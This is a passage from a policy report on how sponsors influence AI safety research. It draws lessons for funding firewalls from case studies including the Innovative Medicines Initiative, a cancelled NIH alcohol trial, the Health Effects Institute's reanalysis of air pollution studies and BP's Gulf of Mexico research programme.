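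Developers could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. US enforcers want to hear more about proposed collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

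The main weakness of guidance is that it does not bind private plaintiffs. If the Justice Department had approved a slowdown in a business review letter, subscribers could still have sued. A statutory exemption could block those suits, which is the best reason to prefer one. But it would also take away customers' remedy if developers used safety as an excuse to delay better products or keep out competitors.

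A fund for alignment research or a shared testing programme can start without settling this dispute. It can notify the government under the cooperative research statute, which would limit the damages private plaintiffs could win. It could also request a business review letter for its riskier plans, such as tests of unreleased models. But its contracts should not include any agreement on release dates or the pace of development, because one such clause could expose the members to triple damages and put the rest of the research at risk.

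## How sponsors steer the research they pay for

A fund for AI safety research can comply with competition law and still produce research that mainly suits its sponsors, even if nobody falsifies data. Sponsors have six main ways to influence research, and a rule that blocks one may leave the others open.

| Channel | What a sponsor can do | How it might happen in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Pay for some topics and leave others without money | A developer funds work on jailbreaks but not on whether its chatbot makes users dependent. |
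| Study design | Favour a test that is likely to miss harm | An evaluation gives a model one hour for a task that takes it a day. |
| Access to data | Decide who sees the data and what they may do with them | Outsiders get only the conversations that the developer has picked. |
| Publication | Delay, edit or block results | A developer calls an embarrassing finding a trade secret. |
| Careers | Hire, promote or dismiss researchers | An academic who hopes to work for a developer softens a critical paper. |
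| Threat of withdrawal | Hint that money or access may end | An evaluator fears that a harsh report will cost it access to the next model. |

### How drug companies set the questions

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), the European programme behind the MELLODDY project, gave companies unusual control over the choice of research questions. The European Commission and EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, launched it in 2008. Its first phase had a budget of €2 billion, and its second, which began in 2014, had up to €3.276 billion. The Commission contributed half of this in cash, which industry and other partners had to match. The public money went to universities, small companies and non-profits, and EFPIA's members received none of it.

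In most calls for proposals in the second phase of the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), drug companies settled the research question before academics could apply. Of the 23 calls, 16 had two stages, according to the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative* (2024), carried out by the consultancy Prognos. In these calls, a group of drug companies first agreed to support a topic. Companies drafted the text of the call with help from IMI's office, and the Commission, national representatives and a scientific committee commented on it. Universities and small companies then competed to work on the topic, and the winners joined the drug companies to write a full proposal.

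Seven "Strategic Governing Groups" developed the topics. *More private than public* (2020), by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group Global Health Advocates, reports that in some groups company representatives outnumbered those from the Commission or the scientific committee by as much as 20 to 1. In 2017, official evaluators described the process as "not transparent and too much top-down industry driven". The companies thought their role was fair because they paid for half of each project.

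EFPIA also used this influence to recruit members. In a membership flyer, EFPIA (2018) offered companies the chance of "shaping the IMI strategies and projects to your company core activity and pipelines". It also promised them places in projects without having to compete for EU funding.

The Commission held half of the seats on IMI's governing board. But a member of the scientific committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that a socially useful project would not happen if no company offered to match the public money. The companies could therefore block a project without using their votes on the board.

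### What a contribution in kind was worth

EFPIA's members contributed about €1.3 billion to the second phase, including €1.15 billion in kind as staff time and laboratory work. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's guidelines (2018) let each company price this work using its normal accounting practices. An independent auditor had to certify the total, but the company chose the auditor and could use its regular one.

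These rules matter because a contribution's valuation determines how much public money it can match. Suppose a company lends a project ten scientists for a year. If it counts only their salaries, at €100,000 each, it has contributed €1 million. If it adds €60,000 each for buildings and management, the same work counts as €1.6 million. The same problem arises when AI developers donate computing power and value it at the price they charge customers.

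Companies could also count the time their staff spent in the Strategic Governing Groups, including the hours spent choosing topics, towards their share of the programme's costs.

IMI's staff had trouble checking the figures. The 2017 evaluators found that companies often refused to show auditors their time sheets, saying these could reveal confidential projects outside IMI. The evaluators doubted that disclosure would do much harm. They also could not compare the contributions with the companies' total research budgets, so they could not tell whether IMI had led to any extra spending.

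EFPIA's *In kind contributions to IMI projects* says that companies report costs "in exactly the same way as the grantees", that independent auditors sign off the reports and that IMI makes spot checks. But under the 2018 guidelines, the cost rules for grantees applied to a company's contributions only if the company chose to follow them.

Even perfect accounts would show only what the companies spent, not whether they would have spent it anyway. *EU medicines initiative assessed* (Research Professional News, 2016) reported on a 2016 evaluation of nine finished projects, which found that industry had contributed €1.64 for every euro from the EU. For the second phase, Prognos calculated a ratio of about 1.04 to 1 but pointed out that the programme's rules required equal contributions. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that EU funding increased the companies' spending.

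EFPIA said that the projects would sometimes save companies a lot of money because they "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as an admission that the public was subsidising the industry's existing plans. EFPIA's statement also fits Irwin and Klenow's sharing hypothesis, under which companies should not need a subsidy to cooperate.

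### The 2020 criticism and what changed afterwards

Corporate Europe Observatory also compared IMI's projects with 25 research priorities the World Health Organization listed in 2013. It found no projects on several of them, including hearing loss, low back pain and heavy bleeding after childbirth. It concluded that IMI had neglected unprofitable diseases, which were supposed to be one of the main reasons for public funding.

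The comparison was rough, because it relied on searching project summaries for keywords. "Ischaemic heart disease" produced no results, for example, although IMI listed three projects on cardiovascular disease. Infectious disease research, including work on Ebola, COVID-19 and antibiotic resistance, received 36 percent of the second phase's spending. Drug companies had long underinvested in new antibiotics and Ebola vaccines, so IMI did address some market failures. The critics had stronger evidence that the companies controlled the agenda than that they had used that control badly.

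EFPIA called the criticism "biased" and listed what the projects had produced, including 136 validated biomarkers (measurements that help doctors track a disease) and eight clinical trial networks. These results are useful, but they don't address the complaint that companies chose the questions. The Commission had told the critics that EFPIA wrote the research agenda "in cooperation with the Commission" and that it matched the EU's and the World Health Organization's priorities.

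The Commission also had a stake in IMI's reputation. Internal documents show that its research department was unhappy with the 2017 evaluations and suggested releasing a fact sheet on IMI's achievements alongside them, which grew into a 21-page brochure. A government that helps run a partnership may be a poor judge of whether companies have captured it.

In 2024, Prognos found that the second phase had beaten many of its targets and brought together rivals that would not otherwise have cooperated. But most of Prognos's 20 interviews were with people who ran the programme, belonged to it or were funded by it.

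The Innovative Health Initiative replaced IMI in 2021. It added trade associations for medical devices, imaging and biotechnology, abolished the Strategic Governing Groups and let anyone suggest topics through a website. Industry holds 4 of the 18 seats on a new advisory panel. But companies have kept some of their influence. In 2023 a group of industry partners was preparing to develop strategic topics, much as EFPIA's members had done before.

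The new programme has stricter rules for valuing project work. Companies' costs must meet the EU's normal eligibility rules. In a briefing, the Innovative Health Initiative (2024) told companies to leave indirect costs out of their staff rates to avoid counting them twice.

However, up to 40 percent of the industry's in-kind contributions can come from "additional activities" outside the projects' agreed tasks. The Innovative Health Initiative's *IHI JU Guidelines for in-kind contribution to additional activities* (2022) gives the example of a company that develops a radiotherapy device internally before a project starts, then lets the project use it. The company might well have developed the device anyway.

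A weaker form of the veto also remains. No project can go ahead unless companies or other contributing partners, such as charities, cover at least 45 percent of its cost, however important the question is to the public.

### A trial that was likely to miss cancer

In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a $100 million trial of moderate drinking. It planned to randomly assign nearly 8,000 people to have one alcoholic drink a day or abstain, then compare how many in each group developed heart disease. The NIH's alcohol institute promised $20 million. Five drinks companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Diageo and Heineken, were to provide another $67.7 million, according to MDLinx's *NIH withdrawal from controversial trial leaves the question*.

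The companies' money went through the NIH's charitable foundation, which should have kept the donors away from the scientists. But an NIH investigation found that officials had been in frequent contact with the industry since 2013. Medical Brief reports that in 2014, scientists proposing the trial told executives it was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe". According to BMJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018), the executives also heard that the trial could supply the evidence needed to recommend alcohol as part of a healthy diet.

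Companies also had a chance to comment on the trial's methods. In August 2014, its lead researcher emailed Diageo, Anheuser-Busch InBev and a trade group answers to their questions about the methods, according to Movendi International's *NIH Shuts Down Controversial Alcohol Study, Citing Improper Ties To Alcohol Industry*.

The NIH questioned whether the design would adequately address other effects of moderate drinking, such as cancer. Alcohol raises the risk of several cancers, but they usually take many years to develop, so a trial long enough to detect a change in heart attacks can easily miss a change in cancer. The researchers could then have truthfully reported that moderate drinkers had fewer heart attacks, and the companies could have advertised the result.

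The New York Times revealed the contacts in March 2018, about a month after the trial began. The NIH cancelled the trial in June. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018) reports that the investigators found several staff members had hidden important facts from colleagues and from the foundation. By then the trial had spent $11.8 million of the companies' donations, according to Healio (2018).

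The lead researcher defended the trial's scientific integrity, and nobody can know what it would have found. But government scientists had sought out the sponsors and offered them a result they would like. A rule that only stops companies from approaching researchers would not have prevented this.

### How sponsorship affects published results

The best measurements of sponsors' influence come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

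| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to show a difference. The last row suggests that sponsored researchers were more likely to draw conclusions their data did not support.

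Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well researchers randomised patients or kept track of them. Sponsored studies were more often at low risk of bias from problems with blinding, the practice of hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. The bias may therefore arise in decisions that the usual quality checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to use for comparison and at what dose.

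Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly, and found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90 percent of the company-sponsored ones. Which of two drugs came out ahead therefore often depended on which company had paid for the trial.

The Cochrane review cannot show how much of the difference sponsorship causes. Companies may choose to test drugs that are more likely to work, which would give their studies better results even without bias. The figures are also averages across many studies, so they don't show whether a particular study is wrong. No one has made a similar comparison for AI safety evaluations, where a developer might gain even more from a favourable result.

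### Who gets to analyse the data

A researcher who never handles the data has to trust whoever does. Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) examined 200 company-funded trials in leading medical journals, all with academic lead authors. The sponsor's employees or contractors helped analyze the data in 73 percent of the trials, while the academic authors did in only 40 percent.

Meta went further than most companies to protect outside researchers' independence when it studied the effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 US election. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers. But Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think it was a good model for others.

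In one of the experiments, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order set by Facebook's algorithm. This made little difference to their political attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, which reduced how much unreliable news it showed. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an unusually safe version of the algorithm. An AI evaluation could go wrong in the same way if a developer strengthened its safeguards during the test and relaxed them afterwards.

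### The tobacco industry's research council

In 1954, after experiments linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, American tobacco companies promised to pay for research on smoking and health. They set up a committee that they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of respected scientists reviewed applications for its ordinary grants, and hundreds of researchers accepted its money.

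When Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed scientists with council grants, more than 90 percent of the 77 who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The council didn't need to persuade these scientists that smoking was safe, because much of its money went to the general biology of cancer and other diseases. This research was often good science, but it posed little threat to cigarette sales, and the companies could cite it as evidence that they were still looking for the answer.

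The board did not control all of the money either. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero et al., 1995) uses internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to describe the council's "special projects". Industry lawyers helped choose these projects without the scientific board's review and favoured scientists who might testify for the companies in court or before Congress. An AI safety fund could have the same weakness if an independent panel awarded most of its grants but donors could pay for other projects under the fund's name.

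Freddy Homburger, who studied the effects of smoke on hamsters, said the council changed his grant to a contract partway through so that it could control what he published. Before his paper came out in 1974, a council official and a lawyer pressed him not to call the animals' tumours cancer. Homburger said they warned him that he would never get another penny if he refused.

The tobacco companies agreed to close the council in their 1998 settlements with US states. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had used it in a decades-long scheme to deceive the public about smoking.

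### Jobs and the threat of withdrawal

Few sponsors have to threaten anyone as openly as Homburger described, because researchers know who may pay them next. In AI, the most likely source of a well-paid job is a company. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading research institutions move to industry.

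Companies can put more pressure on researchers they employ than on those they fund elsewhere. In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names, saying the paper ignored relevant research. She objected and soon lost her job. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Either way, other employees could see that criticising an important product might harm their careers.

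Outside organisations can also worry about losing a sponsor. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with a team of researchers whose leader had praised a European antitrust fine against Google. Google and the family foundation of its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had given New America more than $21 million. New America and Google denied that Google had asked for the team's removal, and New America blamed the leader's behaviour towards colleagues. Disputes like this are hard to settle because an organisation may protect a donor's interests without being asked.

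A sponsor can also cause trouble by being slow to commit. In 2019 at least one IMI call was at risk of delay because drug companies had not promised enough in-kind contributions. The board went ahead without knowing how much they would provide. AI evaluators are in a similar position, since a developer can refuse them its next model without giving a reason.

### What studies of AI research have measured

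Gnewuch and Ruas studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and used the acknowledgements to identify which had company funding. The share of papers that did rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that listed no funding. Companies may pay for better work or have better equipment, so citations alone do not show undue influence.

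Some of the study's more striking claims are weaker than they look. Gnewuch and Ruas say that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of other funded papers. They calculated these figures by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 100 if 100 of its papers each have at least 100 citations.) A group's h-index usually grows more slowly than its number of papers, so this method tends to give smaller groups higher percentages, and the company-funded group had only a fifth as many papers as the other.

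They also describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average. By the same measure, publicly funded and unfunded researchers favoured their own groups even more.

The study probably undercounts companies' involvement. Authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding, and many companies help with computing power, data or models instead of money. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in research on social media. About half of the papers they examined from top journals had ties to the industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and the authors had not disclosed most of these ties.

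*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about which questions get studied. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and examined the 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using the models, such as bias. There were large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation and addictive features.

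A company has a commercial reason to avoid publishing research on how its products harm customers, so business interests would produce this pattern if they guided the choice of topics. The pattern does not prove that they did, because companies may study these harms privately, and alignment is a sensible priority for anyone worried about more powerful models. Universities cannot easily fill the gaps, because the companies hold most of the data on how people use their products.

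### What companies can offer besides money

The best argument for accepting company support is that some research is impossible without it. Only a frontier developer can let outsiders examine the inner workings of its closed models or its incident records. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that money cannot always replace such access.

Companies also build shared tools. Gnewuch and Ruas point to PyTorch, a free software library from Meta that many academics use to train models. Company engineers may also know which problems occur in practice, while an academic who has seen only small models could spend years on a problem that larger models no longer have.

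This argument is stronger when a sponsor provides access than when it provides money. The alcohol companies had no special knowledge or equipment that the trial needed. In 2024, Spanish researchers funded by the European Research Council began recruiting for a large trial of moderate drinking that includes cancer among its main outcomes. Governments could likewise pay for AI safety research that uses openly available models.

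Research on closed models requires the developer's help, but the developer does not have to control the research. It can suggest questions and explain how its systems work while someone else chooses the projects and the researchers decide what to publish. It may refuse to help on those terms, as drug companies could refuse to match the public money for an IMI project. A fund that can't proceed without a particular developer therefore has little bargaining power, even if that developer gives it no cash.

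## Rules that keep sponsors from controlling research

A funding firewall is a set of rules that keep those who pay for research from choosing, running or suppressing it. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Massachusetts, has had one since 1980. HEI funds research on how air pollution affects health. Most of its money comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits vehicle exhaust, and from the companies that have to meet those limits. A finding that exhaust is more harmful than expected could cost the companies a great deal, and a finding that it is less harmful could undermine EPA's rules.

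### Two sponsors and two committees

As of 2000, HEI typically received half its money from EPA and half from 28 makers of vehicles and engines. An independent board of directors governs it. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, and the current chair is Richard Meserve, who once headed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The Health Effects Institute's sponsors have a say in who joins its board. When Meserve and another member joined in 2020, the institute announced that its industry and EPA sponsors had approved them before the board voted. Approval by both sides makes it hard for either to pack the board, but it could also keep out someone both find awkward.

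*HEI's Research and Review Processes* explains that two committees of outside scientists do most of the work at the Health Effects Institute (HEI). One of them, the Research Committee, sets priorities after consulting the sponsors and others, then invites applications. A temporary panel rates the applications for scientific quality, the committee chooses among them, and the board gives final approval after checking how the committee made its choice. The committee then follows each study through progress reports and site visits until the researchers submit their final report.

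The Review Committee, whose members had no part in choosing or overseeing the study, then assesses the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

HEI separates the two jobs because people who have chosen a study and guided it for years tend to want it to succeed. They may overlook a flaw in a method they suggested, or accept a conclusion that goes further than the data. The Review Committee doesn't have to defend earlier decisions about the study because it didn't make them.

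HEI publishes the researchers' report and the commentary together, free of charge, whether or not the study found harm, so neither carmakers nor EPA can suppress a result they dislike. The commentary also makes it harder for researchers to exaggerate their findings, because it gives readers a second opinion.

The sponsors' main opportunity to influence the research comes earlier, when HEI writes its five-year plan. The Health Effects Institute's conflict-of-interest policy also allows sponsors' employees to sit on groups that advise HEI about subjects such as new fuels, provided that those groups don't select, oversee or review studies. Their advice gives HEI useful warning of what manufacturers are about to build, but it could also draw attention away from a pollutant that the manufacturers would rather not discuss.

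### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

HEI's best-known project began with a dispute over other researchers' work. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995, a much larger study using American Cancer Society data found a 17 percent difference in death rates between the cities with the most and least fine-particle pollution. EPA relied partly on these results in 1997 when it set new limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across.

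Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted to examine the original data, and EPA in turn urged Harvard and the American Cancer Society to let other analysts see them. But the researchers had promised to keep participants' personal information confidential. According to the *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) from the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Harvard dean wrote to HEI in April 1997 to request an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society later asked HEI to include its data.

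HEI put a panel of nine experts in charge and excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel checked the strongest applicants for close ties to the original researchers, for research meant to support a position on the new limits, and for work on EPA's scientific review of fine particles. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Experts from industry, government, universities and non-governmental organisations commented on the analysis plan, which HEI also presented for public comment.

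The parties took until March 1998 to sign a data access agreement. Harvard and the American Cancer Society kept ownership of the data. Krewski's team got complete access but had to work on a secure computer system and return or destroy its copies afterwards. HEI's reviewers could examine the new analyses under confidentiality agreements. The original researchers explained their methods and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis.

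The team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the published calculations. It found a few errors, none of which made much difference, and its relative risks were close to the published ones.

| Study | Increase in fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre | Original relative risk of death | Relative risk in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
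| American Cancer Society | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

Krewski's team then tried to make the result go away. It added information that the original researchers had left out of their published analysis, such as how much exercise people took and whether they were married. It also tested features of each city, including income, temperature and the number of hospital beds. Most of these changes had little effect, but a few weakened the link between fine particles and deaths:

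- **Sulfur dioxide.** The link shrank when the team took account of this gas, which was itself associated with higher death rates.
- **Neighbouring cities.** Cities close together tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of scattered cities. Allowing for this also reduced the estimates.
- **Falling pollution.** The air in the six cities became cleaner during the study. When the team included this decline, the link became much weaker but remained statistically significant.

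The team concluded that more than one pollutant might have caused the extra deaths. HEI's reviewers agreed and added that no single study of this kind could prove that air pollution caused the deaths.

Carmakers paid half of HEI's costs, and the reanalysis confirmed the main finding behind a rule that many businesses opposed. This is good evidence that industry money did not determine the result. But the finding suited EPA, which paid the other half. In a dispute between a regulator and the companies it regulates, almost any clear answer will please one side, so balanced funding can't make the answer credible by itself. Readers had better reasons to trust the result in how HEI chose the team, its open plan and its separate review. The report also contained results inconvenient for EPA, especially those on sulfur dioxide.

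### Whether opponents accepted the result

The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* calls the reanalysis a landmark that strengthened the science on fine particles. The institute also paid for a longer study of the American Cancer Society's participants, which extended the follow-up to 18 years, according to DieselNet. That study again found higher death rates where fine-particle pollution was worse.

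Many opponents kept asking for the raw data. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed EPA for data from both studies. In January 2021 EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to research whose data outsiders could not check, but a federal court threw it out within weeks. Some critics also continued to dispute the finding itself. In 2017 one epidemiologist published another reanalysis of the American Cancer Society data and concluded that fine particles do not cause premature deaths.

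The reanalysis could therefore settle whether the original researchers' calculations were correct, at least for people who trusted HEI. It could not satisfy people who wanted to check the data themselves, or who opposed the limits because of their cost. An AI evaluator that examines a developer's confidential records should expect the same division.

The work was also slow, taking more than three years from Harvard's request to the published report. EPA set its limits in the meantime, and HEI timed the work to inform the next review, due in 2002. AI developers replace their models much sooner than that, so a safety consortium would need to agree on data access before a dispute began.

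### How EPA's support changed in 2025

HEI can no longer count on equal funding for its main programme. Its accounts run from July to June.

| Source of income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
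| Other | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

EPA's overall share rose from 52 to 56 percent because its payments for energy research more than doubled. But HEI cannot freely move that money to research on vehicle exhaust. In the main programme, EPA went from paying somewhat less than industry to paying less than half as much. The comparison is approximate because the accounts don't separate vehicle makers' contributions from those of oil companies. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ConocoPhillips, Halliburton and ExxonMobil among the funders of the energy programme.

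Part of the fall may be temporary. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* describes a $25 million grant that ended in March 2025, and the next grant did not start until September. The new grant is also smaller. A federal grant record on HigherGov shows $15 million for the five years to August 2030, or $3 million a year, down from $5 million. If industry keeps paying about $5.3 million a year, EPA will provide roughly 36 percent of their combined contributions to the main programme.

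An earlier version of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) website said that HEI received "balanced funding" from government and industry. *About HEI* now says "joint funding", although the sponsors page still describes the funding as typically balanced.

The institute has small reserves. It spent about $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025, and $2.2 million more the year before. Over those two years, its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million. Only $2.1 million of that was free of donor restrictions, enough to cover about seven weeks of spending.

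The cut came while the Trump administration was trying to shrink EPA. *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), by EDGI, a research group critical of the administration's environmental policy, reports that the administration proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by 54.4 percent. Congress refused to cut nearly that much. *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations*, an update from CASA, a California wastewater association, says most programmes kept roughly their existing funding until the end of September 2026. HEI was still inviting applications for research awards in November 2026.

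Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency will also stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. Even if a firewall keeps EPA from altering a study of how many people exhaust kills, it cannot make the agency give those deaths any weight in a decision.

In this case the government was the less reliable sponsor, although concerns about capture usually focus on companies. Industry's contribution barely changed, but the programme still came to depend more on it. A company's threat to leave would therefore have more influence than before, even if the company did nothing improper.

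### BP's contract for research on its own oil spill

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. On 24 May, BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill, which led to the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI). *From Disaster to Understanding* (2021), a history by GoMRI participants, traces the initiative to a phone call from BP's chief scientist to Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation. Colwell later chaired GoMRI's research board.

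BP was paying for research that might help people who were suing it, and it could have kept control of that research. It tried to control other research in the summer of 2010, when its lawyers offered Gulf Coast scientists consulting contracts for its legal defence. The contracts would have barred the scientists from publishing their findings for up to three years.

The research initiative had very different terms. BP signed the contract in March 2011 with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a non-profit whose members are the governors of the five Gulf states, and the two later amended it several times. The annotated version from GoMRI (2015) sets out who controlled what.

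BP and the alliance each appointed ten of the board's 20 members. All had to be researchers with a recognised record, and neither BP employees nor political appointees could serve. But BP could dismiss any of its ten appointees at any time, "with or without cause", and the alliance could do the same with its own.

**Choosing grants.** BP had to approve any change to the five research themes, which included public health and damage to wildlife, but it could not change them alone. BP and the alliance also had to approve each call for proposals. Only the board could then pick the winners. Outside experts scored the proposals and the board chose among the best, a process modelled on the National Science Foundation's. Board members could not apply for grants, although their universities could.

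BP paid the $500 million in quarterly installments based on the researchers' spending forecasts. It could question their invoices and, if it got no reasonable answer, deduct the disputed amounts from a project's budget. The total did not rise with inflation, so the last year's $50 million bought about 15 percent less than the first year's.

Researchers could publish without BP's approval, apart from any exceptions in the contract's intellectual property and publications policy. They had to put their data in a public archive at a Texas university. The managers would not close a grant until the data had arrived, a rule that was often hard to enforce. The initiative has paid for the archive until 2030.

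The weakest part of the contract was its rule for deadlocks. When the 20-member board could not reach consensus, a decision needed two-thirds of the members, or 14 votes, so seven members could block an award. If the board failed to award all of a year's money, BP no longer had to distribute the remainder through the initiative. BP still had to consult the board and use the money for the same general goals, but it could set up another way of managing it. BP's appointees could in principle have rejected every proposal and sent the money back to BP.

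Nothing in the published history of the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative suggests that BP controlled the research it funded. The initiative awarded more than $410 million for research, including BP's early grants, and kept administrative costs to about 10 percent. It made over 100 awards, ranging from about $41,000 to $21 million. BP would not have liked the history's position that the legal process held the company responsible for 3.19 million barrels of oil, but scientists put the total closer to 5 million.

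Critics at the time worried more about delay. In June 2010 the White House asked BP to involve the Gulf governors, and scientists feared that the negotiations would make them miss the chance to collect early samples. BP gave about $45 million to research institutions that month so work could start. This was a sensible response to an emergency, but BP distributed almost a tenth of the money before the contract's safeguards existed.

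The contract also could not protect scientists from BP's lawyers. In 2012 BP used a subpoena to obtain more than 3,000 confidential emails from researchers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who had helped estimate the size of the leak. They had not done that work for the initiative, but any scientist thinking of studying the spill could see that BP might demand their emails too.

### What each rule prevents

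HEI and the Gulf initiative relied on six main rules, though neither applied all of them fully.

| Rule | Influence it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed in advance | Threats to withdraw support over a bad result | The sponsor can hold up instalments or decline to renew. |
| Appointments outside sponsors' control | Sponsors' choice of questions and researchers | Sponsors may still shape the plan or the call for proposals. |
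| Separate review | Biased study design and exaggerated conclusions | Reviewers cannot assess a study that nobody commissioned. |
| A right to publish | Delay, editing and suppression | Researchers may soften a paper without being asked. |
| Guaranteed data access | Selective release of data | The sponsor can keep any records that the agreement leaves out. |
| Balanced payers | Dependence on one sponsor | Both payers may want to avoid the same question. |

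Advance commitment works best when the sponsor gives up the money completely. BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, had to do this when they settled criminal charges over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The National Academies' *The Gulf Research Program* (2014) describes how $500 million from the settlements went into an endowment that the academies must spend within 30 years. The companies have no say in how it is spent. A frontier developer could endow an AI safety fund in the same way, but it cannot hand over access to models it has not built yet. It would have to promise that access in a contract, with a penalty for breaking the promise.

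Appointments were a weak point in both cases. HEI's sponsors approve new board members, and BP could dismiss half of its research program's board without giving a reason. Fixed terms would help, with dismissal only for misconduct or failure to do the job. A scientific academy could also make the appointments, which would prevent a company from choosing people it expects to be sympathetic.

A review that comes only at the end of a study may be too late. At the end of the cancelled alcohol trial, independent reviewers could have pointed out that the study was unlikely to detect cancer, but the researchers would already have spent most of the money. HEI avoided this problem in its reanalysis by inviting comments on the plan before the main analysis began. AI evaluators could also ask outside experts, before testing begins, whether a test gives the model enough time and the right tools.

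Exceptions to researchers' right to publish need to be narrow, and sponsors need a deadline for using them. If a developer can remove trade secrets from a report and also decide what counts as a trade secret, the right to publish gives researchers little protection.

Data access is the hardest protection to get when the sponsor already owns the data. The Gulf researchers collected most of their own samples, so BP had little to withhold. Harvard and the American Cancer Society owned the data that critics wanted to see, and they agreed to share them under heavy pressure from EPA, industry and Congress. A developer under no such pressure could refuse. An AI safety consortium therefore needs to make access a condition of membership and list the records members must share, such as test results, incident reports and the versions of each model.

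Balancing funding between sponsors is useful mainly when they want different things. The EPA and the carmakers had opposing interests in the limits on fine particles, so each had a reason to object if the other interfered with the research. A government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals may be less eager to fund research that could find problems with their models. Adding a charity or a foreign government as a third funder would reduce this risk.

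None of the six rules does much about career incentives. A scientist with guaranteed funding and a right to publish may still hope to work for the sponsor one day. HEI requires committee members to disclose their financial interests and relationships, which covers existing ties but not future ones. A fund could also bar the people who choose grants or review evaluations from taking a job with a sponsor for a year or two afterwards. That would be harder to ask of the researchers, because the developers employ so much of the field.

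### Why industry should not lead research that may count against it

GAO argued that industry should lead because companies had the knowledge and a financial stake, and this made sense for SEMATECH. If the chip makers chose useless projects, they ended up with worse factories. Even disappointing results helped them, because if they learned that a new machine ruined too many wafers, they could avoid buying it.

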